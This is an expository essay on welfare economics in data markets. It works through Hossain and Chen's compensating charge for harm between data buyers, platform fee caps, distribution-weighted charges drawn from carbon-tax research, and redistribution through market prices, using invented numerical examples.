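Without a charge, each buyer's dominant strategy is to place the order with the highest net gain, because a buyer's own order doesn't change the harm that buyer suffers. In a version of Hossain and Chen's example with 11 buyers and 11 datasets, each buyer has a different favorite with a net gain of 1, and would gain 0.99 from any other dataset. When a buyer takes their favorite, each of the ten others loses 0.1. Other purchases do no harm. Everyone takes their favorite, so everyone ends up with 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. If they had all chosen a dataset other than their favorite, each would have ended up with 0.99.

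With n buyers, the loss approaches n as the advantage of the favorite shrinks towards zero. No market in this model can do worse. Buyers who ignore harm never end up with a lower net gain than they would have in the best outcome, and each of them causes at most 1 of harm. (Hossain and Chen measure the loss as the difference between the highest possible total and the total at the best equilibrium. A ratio would be infinite here.)

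### The charge

The charge for buyer i is

Tᵢ = α × (estimated harm that i causes − estimated harm that i suffers)

where the charge rate α lies between 0 and 1. Whatever one buyer pays another receives, so the charges add up to zero and can raise the total only by changing what people buy.

Buyers still have a dominant strategy under the charge:

1. Buyer i's order has no effect on the harm that i suffers or on the compensation for it, so i can ignore both.
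2. What remains is the net gain from the order minus α times the estimated harm that it causes. The order that maximizes this is the same whatever the others do.
3. Total welfare is the sum of all net gains minus all harm. If we assign each harm to the buyer who causes it, total welfare becomes a sum of separate terms, one for each buyer's order. With α = 1 and accurate estimates, each buyer maximizes exactly their own term, so the total is as high as it can be.

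In the example with 11 buyers, a favorite is worth 1 − α after the charge, so any rate above 0.01 makes everyone switch and removes the whole loss. Other markets need a higher rate. In the earlier case of two rival firms, buying a dataset raises A's utility by 16 or B's by 6 and lowers the other firm's by 8. B stops buying only when the charge, 8α, exceeds its gain of 6, so total welfare stays at 6 until α reaches 0.75 and then jumps to 8.

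The platform needs to estimate only the harm, not what the data is worth to each buyer. Hossain and Chen compare their charge with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, in which bidders pay for the loss their participation causes others. The organizer of a VCG auction collects bids and decides who gets what, whereas here anyone can buy at the posted price and the platform can influence purchases only through the charge.

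A platform that wants revenue can add a constant fee without changing anyone's choice, provided that buyers who order nothing also owe it. Otherwise, the fee would discourage purchases. Buyers who order nothing also receive compensation, which could tempt firms to register just to collect it. This can't happen in the model because the list of buyers is fixed in advance.

### How much of the loss remains?

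Hossain and Chen prove that with accurate estimates, the loss is at most n(1 − α). In short, the argument is to compare a buyer's actual order with the one that buyer would place in the best outcome. Let v be the extra net gain from the actual order and h the extra harm it causes.

1. The buyer preferred the actual order despite the charge, so v is at least αh.
2. The order lowers total welfare by h − v, which is therefore at most (1 − α)h.
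3. No order causes more than 1 of harm, so each buyer accounts for a loss of at most 1 − α, and n buyers for at most n(1 − α).

Errors in the estimates increase the possible loss. For each pair of buyers, Hossain and Chen take the largest difference between the platform's errors on any two orders, and add the sum of these differences to the bound. Only differences matter, because overstating the harm of every order, including the order for nothing, by the same amount doesn't change anyone's choice. The three steps above give a slightly better bound, in which the error term is multiplied by α, so a small charge does little damage even if the estimates are poor.

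The bound n(1 − α) is tight. Suppose α is 0.6 and there are 100 buyers. Each can buy either a harmless dataset for a net gain of 0.39, or a bundle for a net gain of 1 that does 1 unit of harm, spread evenly over the other buyers. After the charge the bundle is worth 0.40 to each buyer, so everyone buys it and ends up with 1 − 1 = 0. If everyone had bought the harmless dataset, total welfare would have been 39, so the loss is 39, close to the bound of 40.

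In this worst case, charging for 60% of the harm does nothing, whereas in the factory example it would remove 84% of the loss. The factory's tons range evenly from very profitable to barely profitable, so every increase in the charge stops some of them. The 100 buyers are identical, so none switches until the charge is high enough to make them all switch.

Hossain and Chen's simulation is more like the factory. They found no public data on prices and utilities in data markets, so they invented a market based on AWS Data Exchange, with 10 categories of data, 177 sellers and 57 buyers. They drew gains and harms at random within each buyer's category and set them to zero elsewhere. Buyers could use at most 10% of the sellers in their category, which is one or two on average. Total welfare rose with α, with most of the improvement reached by α = 0.6. Errors in the estimates reduced the improvement,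 especially at high rates.

Drawing gains and harms at random probably makes the charge look more effective than it would be in practice. If the two are unrelated, a buyer can often find a dataset that is nearly as good and much less harmful. But among close competitors, the data that helps one firm most may also hurt its rivals most. The simulation measured only the sum of utilities, so we can't tell from it how many of the 57 buyers ended up better off.

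### When the harm depends on both purchases

Unlike in the cases so far, the harm a firm suffers can depend on what that firm buys. Suppose two firms in the same industry buy data about consumers. If they buy the same data, they pursue the same customers and reduce each other's profits, but with different data they can pursue different customers. Hossain and Chen call this joint externality, and without a charge it can leave a market with no equilibrium in which buyers make definite choices.

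Suppose A and B each choose one of two datasets, and either dataset brings either firm a net gain of 1. A loses 1 if they choose the same dataset, and B loses 1 if they choose different ones. Without a charge, one firm always ends up with 0 and could get 1 by switching. With a charge, the harmed firm ends up with α and the other with 1 − α. If α is below 0.5, the harmed firm wants to switch. If α is above 0.5, the other firm wants to switch, because it would be better off being harmed and compensated. If α is exactly 0.5, neither firm gains by switching.

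The rate of 0.5 works in general because it makes every pair of buyers split the harm between them equally. When one buyer then changes their order, their utility changes by the same amount as the sum of all net gains minus half of all harm. Every switch that benefits a buyer therefore raises this quantity. There are only finitely many combinations of orders, so the switching must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

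At the equilibrium where this quantity is highest, total welfare is at most n/2 below its maximum. Moving from there to the outcome with the highest total welfare can't raise total gains minus half of total harm. It can therefore raise total welfare, which is total gains minus *all* harm, by at most half of the reduction in harm. Total harm is at most n, so it can't fall by more than n.

If α differs from 0.5 or the estimates are wrong, Hossain and Chen can guarantee only an approximate equilibrium, in which no buyer could gain more than a certain amount by switching. In the example with two datasets, that amount is 2|α − 0.5|. Their simulations of joint externality show the largest improvements when α is near 0.5.

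A rate near 0.5 works reasonably well in both models, so it may be a sensible choice for a platform that doesn't know which kind of harm it faces. But Hossain and Chen call it a "silver bullet", which seems too strong. A loss of n/2 is still half of the largest possible loss, the theorem doesn't rule out buyers settling on a worse equilibrium, and a higher rate gives a better guarantee when harm doesn't depend on the victim's purchases.

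### Whose welfare does the total include?

Leaving out the sellers can change which outcome is best. In the case of the two rival firms, the dataset is priced at 4, and copying it costs nothing. B's purchase is worth 10 to B and harms A by 8, so it adds 2 to total welfare if the total includes the seller. If the total includes only buyers, the price is also subtracted, and the same purchase is a loss of 2. With the seller included, total welfare is 14 if both firms buy and 12 if only A does, so the full charge of 8 lowers welfare by keeping B from buying. The right charge would be 4, the harm minus the price, and B would still buy. A platform that cares about sellers should therefore charge less than Hossain and Chen propose.

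Sellers might also respond to the charge by changing their prices, which the model holds fixed. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that researchers had not yet examined how harm between buyers relates to data pricing. It adds that one buyer's data can benefit another if they collaborate, which would call for a subsidy. According to *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026), a uniform price for every record is not generally an equilibrium when data sellers compete. When sellers could instead use a price per record that rises with quantity, prices settled at an exact equilibrium in all of the paper's simulations of a market for news data.

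The people whom the data describes are also missing. *Too Much Data* models users whose data reveals information about other users. Once other people's data has revealed much about someone, that person has less reason to protect their own, so the price of data falls and people share too much. A charge for the harm that firms buying the data do to each other wouldn't directly address this.

The most serious omission may be the firms' customers. In Hossain and Chen's example of two firms with competing models, a firm's utility is the improvement in its own model minus the improvement in its rival's. When we add the two utilities, the improvements cancel and only the cost of the data remains, so the total is highest when neither firm buys any. With α = 1, the charge would make each firm pay the full value of its improvement, so neither would buy data and customers would miss out on better products.

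Pigou rejected this kind of charge. Some of his contemporaries thought railways should compensate canals, or that towns should hold back electric lighting to protect their gas works. He replied that whatever the old producers lose through lower prices, their customers gain. This argument depends on the improvement reaching customers, so it is strong for firms that use data to make a better product but weaker for trading firms that use data to profit at other traders' expense. Before charging for harm to competitors, a regulator would need to know how much of that harm is offset by gains to others.

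The same difficulty appears in a newer model by Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, where firms swap data and then compete on the accuracy of their predictions. Each firm's utility is its market share, and shares always add up to 1, so total welfare is the same for every exchange, however accurate the predictions become. Tang and colleagues instead look for stable exchanges, in which no group of firms would rather leave and swap data only among themselves. A stable exchange always exists if all customers go to the most accurate firm. If customers respond gradually to differences in accuracy, one may not exist, but equal revenue sharing within each group guarantees one. Payments between rivals can therefore be useful even when they can't raise total welfare.

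### Fees that have nothing to do with harm

Most platform fees exist to earn money for the platform. A fee of 30% of the price is the same however many competitors the purchase harms, so it doesn't steer buyers towards less harmful purchases. It can also lower total welfare by keeping sellers off the platform.

*Platform Equilibrium* (Eden, Ma and Parkes, 2023) studies a market in which each seller has one item and each buyer wants one. Sellers can deal directly with the buyers they know, or pay a platform a fraction of the price to reach every buyer. Total welfare is the sum of what the items are worth to the buyers who get them, so it includes the money that sellers and the platform receive. If a regulator caps the platform's fraction at f, every equilibrium achieves at least (1 − f)/(2 − f) of the highest possible total welfare. For a cap of 30%, this is 0.7/1.7, or about 0.412.

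An invented example comes close to this limit. Two sellers each know one buyer, who values the seller's item at 1. Each item would be worth 2.4 to the other seller's buyer. If neither seller joins the platform, both sell at a price of 1, and the total is 2. A seller who joined alone could reach the other buyer, but that buyer can already get an item worth 1 elsewhere and would pay at most 1.4. After the 30% fee the seller would keep 0.98, which is less than 1, so neither joins. If both joined, they could swap buyers and the total would be 4.8. The equilibrium total of 2 is only 42% of that.

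The general proof uses the same comparison. Take a seller who stays off the platform and whose item would be worth V to its ideal buyer. Let s be the item's value to its current buyer, and w the value of what the ideal buyer has now. By joining, the seller could charge at least V − w. Staying away is worthwhile only if (1 − f)(V − w) is at most s, so V is at most s/(1 − f) + w. Summing over all sellers gives the bound that the highest possible total welfare is at most 1/(1 − f) + 1 times the actual total welfare.

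Even a fee of zero guarantees just half of the highest possible total welfare, because sellers may still fail to coordinate on joining the platform. Lowering the cap on the fee from 30% to 15% raises the guaranteed share from 0.41 to 0.46, so most of the possible shortfall at these rates comes from poor coordination among sellers rather than the fee. If the total excludes the platform's revenue, the guaranteed share at 30% drops to 0.29. With no cap, a platform may prefer few sellers because that keeps prices high, and the share that Eden and colleagues can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

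Real platforms can respond to a cap in ways this model leaves out. Sullivan (2024), in *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market*, explains that a cap on restaurants' commissions may lead delivery platforms to raise consumers' fees, which reduces orders. But the cap may also lead more restaurants to join and lower their prices, so theory alone can't settle the net effect. In simulations of US food delivery, caps help restaurants but reduce total welfare, mainly by hurting consumers.

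The gains may not go to the restaurants that the caps are meant to help either. According to Public Health Post's *Greedflation*, independent restaurants' net revenue fell after regulators capped commissions, while chains' revenue grew. Platforms had become less likely to recommend independent restaurants and promoted chains instead. But Ma (2026), in *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*, found in simulations that platforms under a cap can both sustain their revenue and support smaller sellers by changing which buyers and sellers they match. A regulator who caps fees may therefore also need to monitor which sellers the platform recommends.

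## How would the charge change if the aim were the product or the minimum?

Total welfare is highest when buyers pay for all the harm they do. For Nash or egalitarian welfare, the best charge can be higher than that, lower, or zero. It depends mainly on who receives the money and on whether the buyers who do harm are richer or poorer than those who suffer it. No published paper seems to work this out for Hossain and Chen's charge, so the results about data buyers below are original derivations with invented numbers. They use methods from research on pollution taxes, where economists have studied similar questions for decades.

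The closest existing work is probably *Balancing Costs and Utilities in Future Networks via Market Equilibrium with Externalities*, in which buyers have fixed budgets and a regulator caps their total emissions. The market maximizes budget-weighted Nash welfare within the cap, and prices include an emission charge just high enough to enforce the cap. For example, if two buyers have budgets of 1 each, every unit of computing emits one ton and nothing else is scarce, a cap of 10 tons leads to a charge of 0.2 per unit. A cap of 5 tons leads to a charge of 0.4. Emissions don't lower anyone's utility in the model, so the regulator has to choose the cap beforehand, and a data platform can't use the model to decide how much harm to allow.

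### If money can move freely

Suppose the platform knows everyone's utility and can order any lump-sum transfers between buyers. All three objectives then lead to the same purchases:

1. Take any purchases and payments, and suppose that other purchases would give a higher total. The platform could switch to those, use payments to keep everyone at their old utility, and divide what is left over. Everyone would gain, so all three objectives would rise. The best purchases are therefore the ones with the highest total, W.
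2. The payments decide how n buyers share W. Somebody always gets W/n or less, so the minimum is highest when everyone gets exactly W/n.
3. If two buyers have different utilities a and b, giving each of them the average raises their product from ab to ab + ((a − b)/2)². So the product is also highest when everyone gets W/n, provided that W is positive.

In the earlier two-buyer example, a large firm A can buy a wide, medium or small bundle. These add 1.00, 0.65 and 0.40 to A's utility and reduce a small firm B's utility by 0.30, 0.10 and 0. B also buys a harmless dataset that adds 0.40 to its own utility. Without payments between the firms, the medium bundle gave the highest product of utilities, and the small bundle gave the highest minimum. If the firms can pay each other any amount, A should buy the wide bundle under every objective, because its total utility of 1.10 is the highest. Maximizing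 the product or the minimum then requires A to pay B 0.45, which leaves each firm with 0.55.

A platform could reach this outcome with Hossain and Chen's charge plus a fixed payment. At α = 1, the compensation a buyer receives cancels the harm that buyer suffers, so each buyer ends up with their own net gain minus the harm they cause, which is 0.70 for A and 0.40 for B. A fixed payment of 0.15 from A to B leaves each with 0.55 and doesn't affect what either buys. The platform needs to know only the harm of 0.30 to set the charge, but to calculate the fixed payment it also has to know that A's bundle is worth 1.00 to A and B's dataset is worth 0.40 to B.

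The argument relies on quasi-linear utility. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2025) points out that this assumption typically fails for climate policy, because people's willingness to pay for lower emissions depends on their income, so moving money between countries changes how much they should cut. A weaker result holds without the assumption. *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions?* (Chichilnisky and Heal 1994) showed that the last ton of emissions cut should cost the same in every country only if lump-sum transfers are possible or distribution doesn't matter. If neither condition holds, the usual case for a single world carbon price fails.

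Full equality can also take a lot of money. *Achieving Equitability with Subsidy* (2025) gives an example in which total value is highest when one of n participants gets all m goods, which are worth m to that participant. Raising everyone else to that level with outside money costs (n − 1)m. With 10 participants and 100 goods, that is 900, nine times the value of the goods. If the participants pay each other instead, the one with all the goods has to pay the others a total of 90.

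Avoiding envy can be cheaper than full equality, depending on the objective. Narayan, Suzuki and Vetta (2021), in *Two Birds With One Stone*, look for allocations that are envy-free once payments count as part of utility. Suppose there are 10 people with additive utilities and no good is worth more than $1 to anyone. However many goods there are, payments and receipts totaling at most $200 are enough to reach about 35% of the highest Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) available without payments, and to do so without envy. But reaching half of the highest total welfare without envy can require payments and receipts of at least 4 cents per good, which is $4,000 for 100,000 goods. Total welfare may be highest when nearly everything goes to one person, who then has to compensate the other nine.

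### If the charge is the only tool

Now suppose the platform can't order fixed payments and can choose only α. A pays B a share α of the harm it causes. The wide bundle is then worth 1.00 − 0.30α to A, the medium bundle 0.65 − 0.10α, and the small one 0.40. A keeps buying the wide bundle until α reaches 1.75.

| α | A buys | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
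| 0 | Wide | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Wide | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.213 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Wide | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.280 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | Wide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.303 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Medium | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Small | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.40 |

Up to α = 1.75, the charge only moves money from A to B. Total welfare stays the same, so a platform that cares only about the total has no reason to charge. The product and the minimum are highest at α = 1.5, where A pays B 1.5 times the harm. Above 1.75, the charge also pushes A to less valuable bundles, and the two firms end up equal or nearly equal but have less in total.

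Hossain and Chen allow only rates from 0 to 1, and within that range the product and the minimum are both highest at 1. One reason to keep the limit is that above 1, B is better off when A harms it than when A doesn't, so B would have no reason to protect itself, for example by moving into a market where A's data doesn't matter. Hossain and Chen's basic model leaves out such choices.

The result reverses if the poorer firm does the harm. Suppose A buys a harmless dataset that adds 1.00 to its utility. B can buy a broad dataset that raises B's utility by 0.30 and lowers A's by 0.20, or a narrow one that raises B's utility by 0.15 and does no harm. B prefers the broad dataset when α is below 0.75.

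| α | B buys | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Broad | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.240 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | Broad | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.180 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Narrow | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The sum is highest when α is above 0.75, but the product and the minimum are highest when there is no charge. The charge either takes money from B to compensate a richer firm or makes B give up half of its gain to benefit that firm.

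If negative rates were possible, the product and the minimum would be highest at α = −1.25. A would pay B 0.25 while B harmed it, and each would end up with 0.55. Free lump-sum transfers would do better. With α = 1 and a fixed payment of 0.425 from A to B, B would buy the narrow dataset and each firm would end up with 0.575.

A real market probably contains both kinds of harm, in which case a single α helps some poor firms at the expense of others. Governments face the same problem with pollution. *Should Pollution Taxes be Targeted at Income Redistribution?* (Jacobs and van der Ploeg, 2017) finds that a pollution tax should generally be higher if pollution hurts the poor more, and lower if the poor spend a larger share of their income on polluting goods. Both can be true at once. In the United Kingdom, energy is the largest expense after food for the poorest tenth of households and the smallest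 for the richest tenth. But poor children tend to live and go to school closer to busy roads. Traffic congestion, however, hurts the rich more, because their time is worth more money.

### If the payer gets the money back

A platform may be unable to compensate victims, perhaps because it can't tell who they are or because firms would pose as victims to collect the money. It can instead return each buyer's charges to that buyer as a fixed sum. The sum has to be set in advance, because if it rose with what the buyer actually paid, the charge would have no effect.

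The charge then changes purchases but doesn't move money between firms. The best rate comes from comparing what the platform wants with what the payer wants. Suppose A chooses how much to buy. Let g be A's gain from the last unit and h the harm that unit does to B.

1. If A buys one more small unit, the objective rises by A's welfare weight times g and falls by B's welfare weight times h. At the best quantity, the two are equal, so g equals h times B's weight divided by A's.
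2. A buys until g equals the charge on the last unit, which is αh.
3. A therefore stops at the best quantity if α equals the victim's welfare weight divided by the payer's.

Under total welfare all weights are 1, so α is 1. Under Nash welfare each agent's weight is 1 divided by its utility, so α is the payer's utility divided by the victim's. For A's medium bundle, this is 0.65/0.30, or about 2.2. A chooses the medium bundle at that rate, as it would at any rate between 1.75 and 2.5. Across the CES family, α is the ratio of the payer's utility to the victim's, raised to the power 1 − ρ.

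If a purchase harms several firms, the platform can apply a separate rate to each harm. Suppose A has utility 0.65, and its purchase does equal harm to two firms, one with utility 0.30 and the other with 1.30. Under Nash welfare, A should pay 2.17 times the harm to the first and 0.5 times the harm to the second, which totals 1.33 times their combined harm.

Because the rule compares small changes, it can fail when a firm has only a few options. At ρ = −1, the medium bundle is best, and the rule gives a rate of 4.7 at that bundle. But any rate above 2.5 makes A buy the small bundle instead. The platform then has to compare the bundles directly.

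In this example, A can buy any amount of data. A's gain per extra unit falls steadily from 10 on the first unit to 0 on the tenth. B's utility would be 28 without any harm, and each unit A buys reduces it by 3.

| Objective | Best α, with refund to A | Units | A's utility | B's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | 10 | 50 | −2 | 48 |
| Total welfare (ρ = 1) | 1 | 7 | 45.5 | 7 | 52.5 |
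| Nash welfare (ρ → 0) | 2 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| ρ = −1 | 2.25 | 3.26 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 45.5 |
| Egalitarian welfare (ρ → −∞) | 2.54 | 2.37 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 41.8 |

As ρ falls, the best rate approaches 2.54, at which A stops buying just as the two firms' utilities become equal. The rate stays finite even though the exponent 1 − ρ grows without limit, because a higher rate also brings the utilities closer together, so their ratio approaches 1. Above 2.54, A would be the worse-off firm. If A were better off than B however little it bought, any rate high enough to stop the harm altogether would maximize the minimum. If A were always worse off than B, the best charge would be zero.

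The platform can't find the rate by plugging current utilities into the Nash formula. At α = 1, A's utility is 45.5 and B's is 7, so the formula gives a rate of 6.5. At that rate, A buys nothing and has a utility of 0, so the formula gives 0. At a rate of 0, A buys 10 units and B's utility is negative. The platform would have to change the rate in small steps, or know enough about A's gains to calculate the right rate in advance.

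If the money goes to the victim, B, the best rates under all three objectives are similar in this example. At α = 1, A still buys 7 units and has 24.5, while B is fully compensated and has 28. The best rate under Nash welfare is about 0.93, which leaves A with 25.9 and B with 26.6. Under egalitarian welfare it is about 0.92, and both have 26.2. Both rates keep the sum within 0.1 of its maximum. If the money is returned to the payers instead, the best rate for the minimum is more than two and a half times the best rate for the sum.

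A second formula covers the case with compensation. Let s be the proportional fall in harm for each unit by which α rises. A small increase in α moves money from A to B in proportion to the harm. It also makes A do less harm, which costs B money if α is above 1, because B was getting more than full compensation. Setting the two effects against each other gives

α = 1 + (1 − A's welfare weight / B's welfare weight) / s

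The best rate is therefore above 1 if the victim has the higher weight and below 1 if the payer does. It is furthest from 1 when purchases barely respond to the charge, because the platform can then move money between them with little loss of total welfare.

### What carbon prices show about the weighted rate

Countries usually keep the revenue from their own carbon taxes, so international climate policy resembles a charge with a refund to the payer. In Lang's model, each country's wealth is fixed and no money moves between countries. The best carbon price for a country is then the welfare-weighted sum of the harm a ton does to every country, divided by the paying country's own welfare weight. Rich countries have low weights, so they should face higher prices.

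Lang calls this planner utilitarian, but the result looks more like Nash welfare in the examples above because Lang measures utility differently. Here a firm's utility is an amount of money, whereas in Lang's model an extra dollar adds less utility the richer someone is. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, adding utilities ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying consumption levels. The best carbon price is then proportional to consumption per person, so a country with ten times the consumption per person of another should have ten times its carbon price.

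Many climate models avoid this conclusion by using Negishi weights, which are higher for richer people and exactly cancel the lower value of their extra dollars. The best price is then the sum of everyone's monetary losses, the same in every country, just as α = 1 maximizes total welfare in the data market. In Lang's simulation of the world economy, when prices can differ between countries, total emissions are 21% lower under the utilitarian planner than with Negishi weights, because the extra cuts in rich countries more than make up for the poorest countries cutting less. Budolfson and Dennig's *Optimal global climate policy and regional carbon prices* also argues that prices that differ between regions may increase welfare when nobody compensates poor countries.

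If the price must be the same everywhere, Lang's utilitarian planner sets it about 15% higher than with Negishi weights. In theory it could also be lower, because it is higher only if poorer countries prefer a higher world price than richer ones do. In the simulation, the increase comes mainly from Africa, which has the largest losses from an extra ton and the fastest population growth. Africa's preferred world price is more than twice that of the United States.

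Within one country, the government can choose who gets the revenue. *The Unequal Costs of Pollution* (Cantore, Di Bartolomeo and Gaudio, 2025) models a carbon tax on firms owned by richer households. If the government can redistribute all income freely, it makes everyone's consumption equal and sets the tax at the social cost of carbon. If it can hand out only the tax revenue, the average tax is the social cost of carbon multiplied by the average value of an extra dollar across all households and divided by its average value to those who receive the revenue.

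Suppose a fifth of households are poor and the rest are rich, and an extra dollar is worth 3.5 times as much to the poor as to the rich. On average, an extra dollar is then worth 1.5 times what it is worth to the rich. If the revenue goes back to the rich owners, who also bear the tax, the best tax is 1.5 times the benchmark. The same rule applies to a data buyer who gets the charge back. If everyone gets an equal refund, the best tax equals the benchmark. If all the revenue goes to the poor, the best tax is 1.5/3.5, or 43%, of the benchmark, because each ton of emissions then raises money for the people who need it most.

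That last result seems to conflict with the first data-market example, where paying the money to the poorer firm was a reason to raise the rate. The results seem to differ because Cantore and colleagues' planner counts the revenue from one more ton at a given tax rate, but not the extra revenue per ton from a higher rate. A planner who counted both would have a reason to set a higher tax.

### If an income tax can do the redistributing

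A government with an income tax doesn't need to use a pollution tax to help the poor. The pollution tax should equal the harm from the pollution unless it redistributes more efficiently than the income tax.

Jacobs and van der Ploeg prove that a pollution tax should correct only the harm from pollution, and not also redistribute income, when each extra dollar of income raises spending on the polluting good by the same amount for everyone. This holds even if the poor spend a larger share of their income on polluting goods. In this case, the pollution tax and the income tax redistribute equally well and discourage work equally, but the pollution tax also distorts what people buy. The planner still gives more weight to harm that falls on the poor when calculating the tax. If the tax is below this level, the government can raise it and change the income tax so that everyone gains.

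This condition holds for many common utility functions, including quasi-linear ones like those of the data buyers. But Jacobs and van der Ploeg note that real spending on fuel doesn't seem to fit it. In their simulations with a more realistic pattern of fuel demand, the best tax differs from the harm.

Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025), in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, find that the departure is tiny for carbon in the United States. They separate two reasons why poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on energy: they have less money, and their needs or tastes differ, for example because of where they live. Only the second reason justifies a different tax, since an income tax can deal with the first.

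Craig and colleagues compared spending across 46,918 households with the answers of 1,448 people to a survey about how they would spend a higher income. The patterns were very similar, which suggests that lack of money explains most of the difference in spending. If a ton of carbon does $200 of harm, a tax equal to the harm is about 40 cents per dollar spent on energy, and the best single rate is only 0.2 cents lower. If the rate could vary with income, it would be 1.5 cents lower for households with incomes near $100,000 and about 3 cents higher for those near $250,000. The survey answers are hypothetical, so these small differences are probably less reliable than the overall result.

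Studies with different assumptions find more reason to adjust the charge for distribution. *Pigouvian Income Taxation* (Ahlvik, Liski and Mäkimattila, 2023) concludes that the best externality tax can rise or fall with income, and that whether it exceeds the harm depends on the welfare weights. In *Taxing Externalities Without Hurting the Poor* (Pai and Strack, 2022), the planner can't observe how much people value money, and a tax equal to the harm is optimal only if richer people have higher welfare weights.

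A data platform has no income tax, and the nearest equivalent might be a membership fee that rises with a firm's revenue. A platform that could charge such a fee might leave α at 1 and use the money to help poorer firms. Without such a fee, the case for changing α is stronger for a platform than for a government.

### Which harm counts as normal?

The product also depends on the baseline. When firms can harm each other, "buying nothing" doesn't define a single baseline, because what B then has depends on what A does. B has 0 if A also buys nothing, but −0.30 if A buys the wide bundle.

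With free payments, the product is highest when both firms gain the same amount over their baselines. The wide bundle in the first example gives the firms a total of 1.10 to share.

| What counts as zero | A's baseline | B's baseline | A's utility | B's utility | A pays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market without intervention | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Buying nothing while the other firm buys | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
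| Neither firm buys | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B buys and A doesn't | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The second baseline treats the harm from A's purchase as normal, so B starts lower and gets less. It also rewards firms for being able to do harm, since a more harmful A would push B's baseline down further. The last baseline entitles B to the full gain it would have without any harm from A. Maximizing the smallest gain over the baseline leads to the same four splits. Maximizing the smallest utility instead gives each firm 0.55, whatever the baseline.

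The second split matches the outcome of Hossain and Chen's charge at α = 1, but only by coincidence. If B's dataset were worth 0.60 instead of 0.40, the second baseline would give A 0.80 and B 0.50, while the charge would leave A with 0.70 and B with 0.60.

Whether a platform should intervene at all can also depend on the baseline. Suppose A gets its charges back, so no money moves between the firms. If both baselines are 0, the product is highest with the medium bundle, and the platform has to set a rate between 1.75 and 2.5 to make A buy it. With a baseline of −0.30 for B, the products are 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40 for the wide bundle, 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 for the medium one and 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 for the small one. The product is now slightly higher with the wide bundle, which A buys without any charge.

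A baseline of 0 for everyone works well with α = 1, because no buyer can end up below it if the estimates are accurate and buying nothing causes no harm. At that rate, a buyer's utility is their net gain minus the harm they cause. Both are 0 if they buy nothing, so a buyer who buys something must expect at least 0. The guarantee would fail if a firm could harm others by buying nothing. For example, a company that didn't buy data on security threats might pass malware on to its partners. Hossain and Chen's general model doesn't rule out this kind of harm.

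The guarantee also fails at lower rates, because victims then bear part of the harm. At α = 0.9, a firm that gains 0.30 from harmless data and loses 0.50 to each of ten rivals gets compensation for 4.5 of the 5 it loses, so it ends up at −0.20. The same happens at α = 1 if the platform underestimates the harm by 10%. Even with perfect estimates, a firm that finds nothing worth buying ends up at 0 when α is 1, and a single 0 makes the whole product 0. To maximize the product, a platform would need to pay such firms something or choose a lower baseline for them.

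## What can be done when the planner cannot see who is worse off?

When a planner knows everyone's utility and can order lump-sum transfers, maximizing the sum, the product or the minimum of utilities leads to the same purchases, and only the payments differ. This no longer holds if the planner can't see who is worse off. In the example of the two data buyers, equalizing utilities required the large firm A to pay the small firm B 0.45. A platform that can't tell the firms apart might offer 0.45 to any firm that reports a small gain from its data, but then A would report a small gain too. The platform might instead demand a payment from every firm it thinks can afford one, but a firm it has misjudged can refuse and leave.

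The planner can still learn something from how people trade, since someone who sells for very little may badly need the money. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018), in *Redistribution through Markets*, work out how to use this information. One of their motivating cases is Iran's legal market for kidneys, where the government sets a minimum price partly because donors tend to come from low-income households.

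### A market with poor sellers

In their opening example, there are as many buyers as sellers. Each seller has one unit of a good and each buyer wants one, and people's values for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer with value v who pays p gets a utility of v − p, and a seller with value v who receives p gets mp − v, so a dollar is worth m times as much to sellers as to buyers. At a price of p, a share 1 − p of the buyers want to buy and a share mp of the sellers want to sell. These shares are equal at the competitive price, p = 1/(1 + m). This price falls from 0.50 to 0.20 as m rises from 1 to 4, because each seller's need for money pushes the price down for the others.

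The planner knows m and how values are distributed, but not any individual's value. It maximizes the sum of utilities. Measured in dollars, this sum is total welfare with a fixed welfare weight of m on every seller.

Suppose the planner can set only one price. At a price p above the competitive level, 1 − p units trade, and a lottery decides which willing sellers get to sell. Buyers gain (1 − p)²/2 in total. Willing sellers have values between 0 and mp, so those who sell gain mp/2 on average, or (1 − p)mp/2 in total. The sum is highest at p = (m − 2)/(2m − 2). This exceeds the competitive price only if m is above 3, so the planner imposes a price floor only when a dollar is worth more than three times as much to sellers as to buyers. From m = 3.41, the floor is 1/m, the lowest price at which every seller wants to sell.

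The planner can do better by charging buyers more than it pays sellers. The best buyer price is 1/2 and the best seller price is 1/(2m). This leaves (m − 1)/(4m) for each seller, which the planner pays as a lump sum whether or not they sell.

| m | Competitive price | Best single price | Buyer price with a wedge | Seller price with a wedge | Lump sum per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
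| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3.4 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

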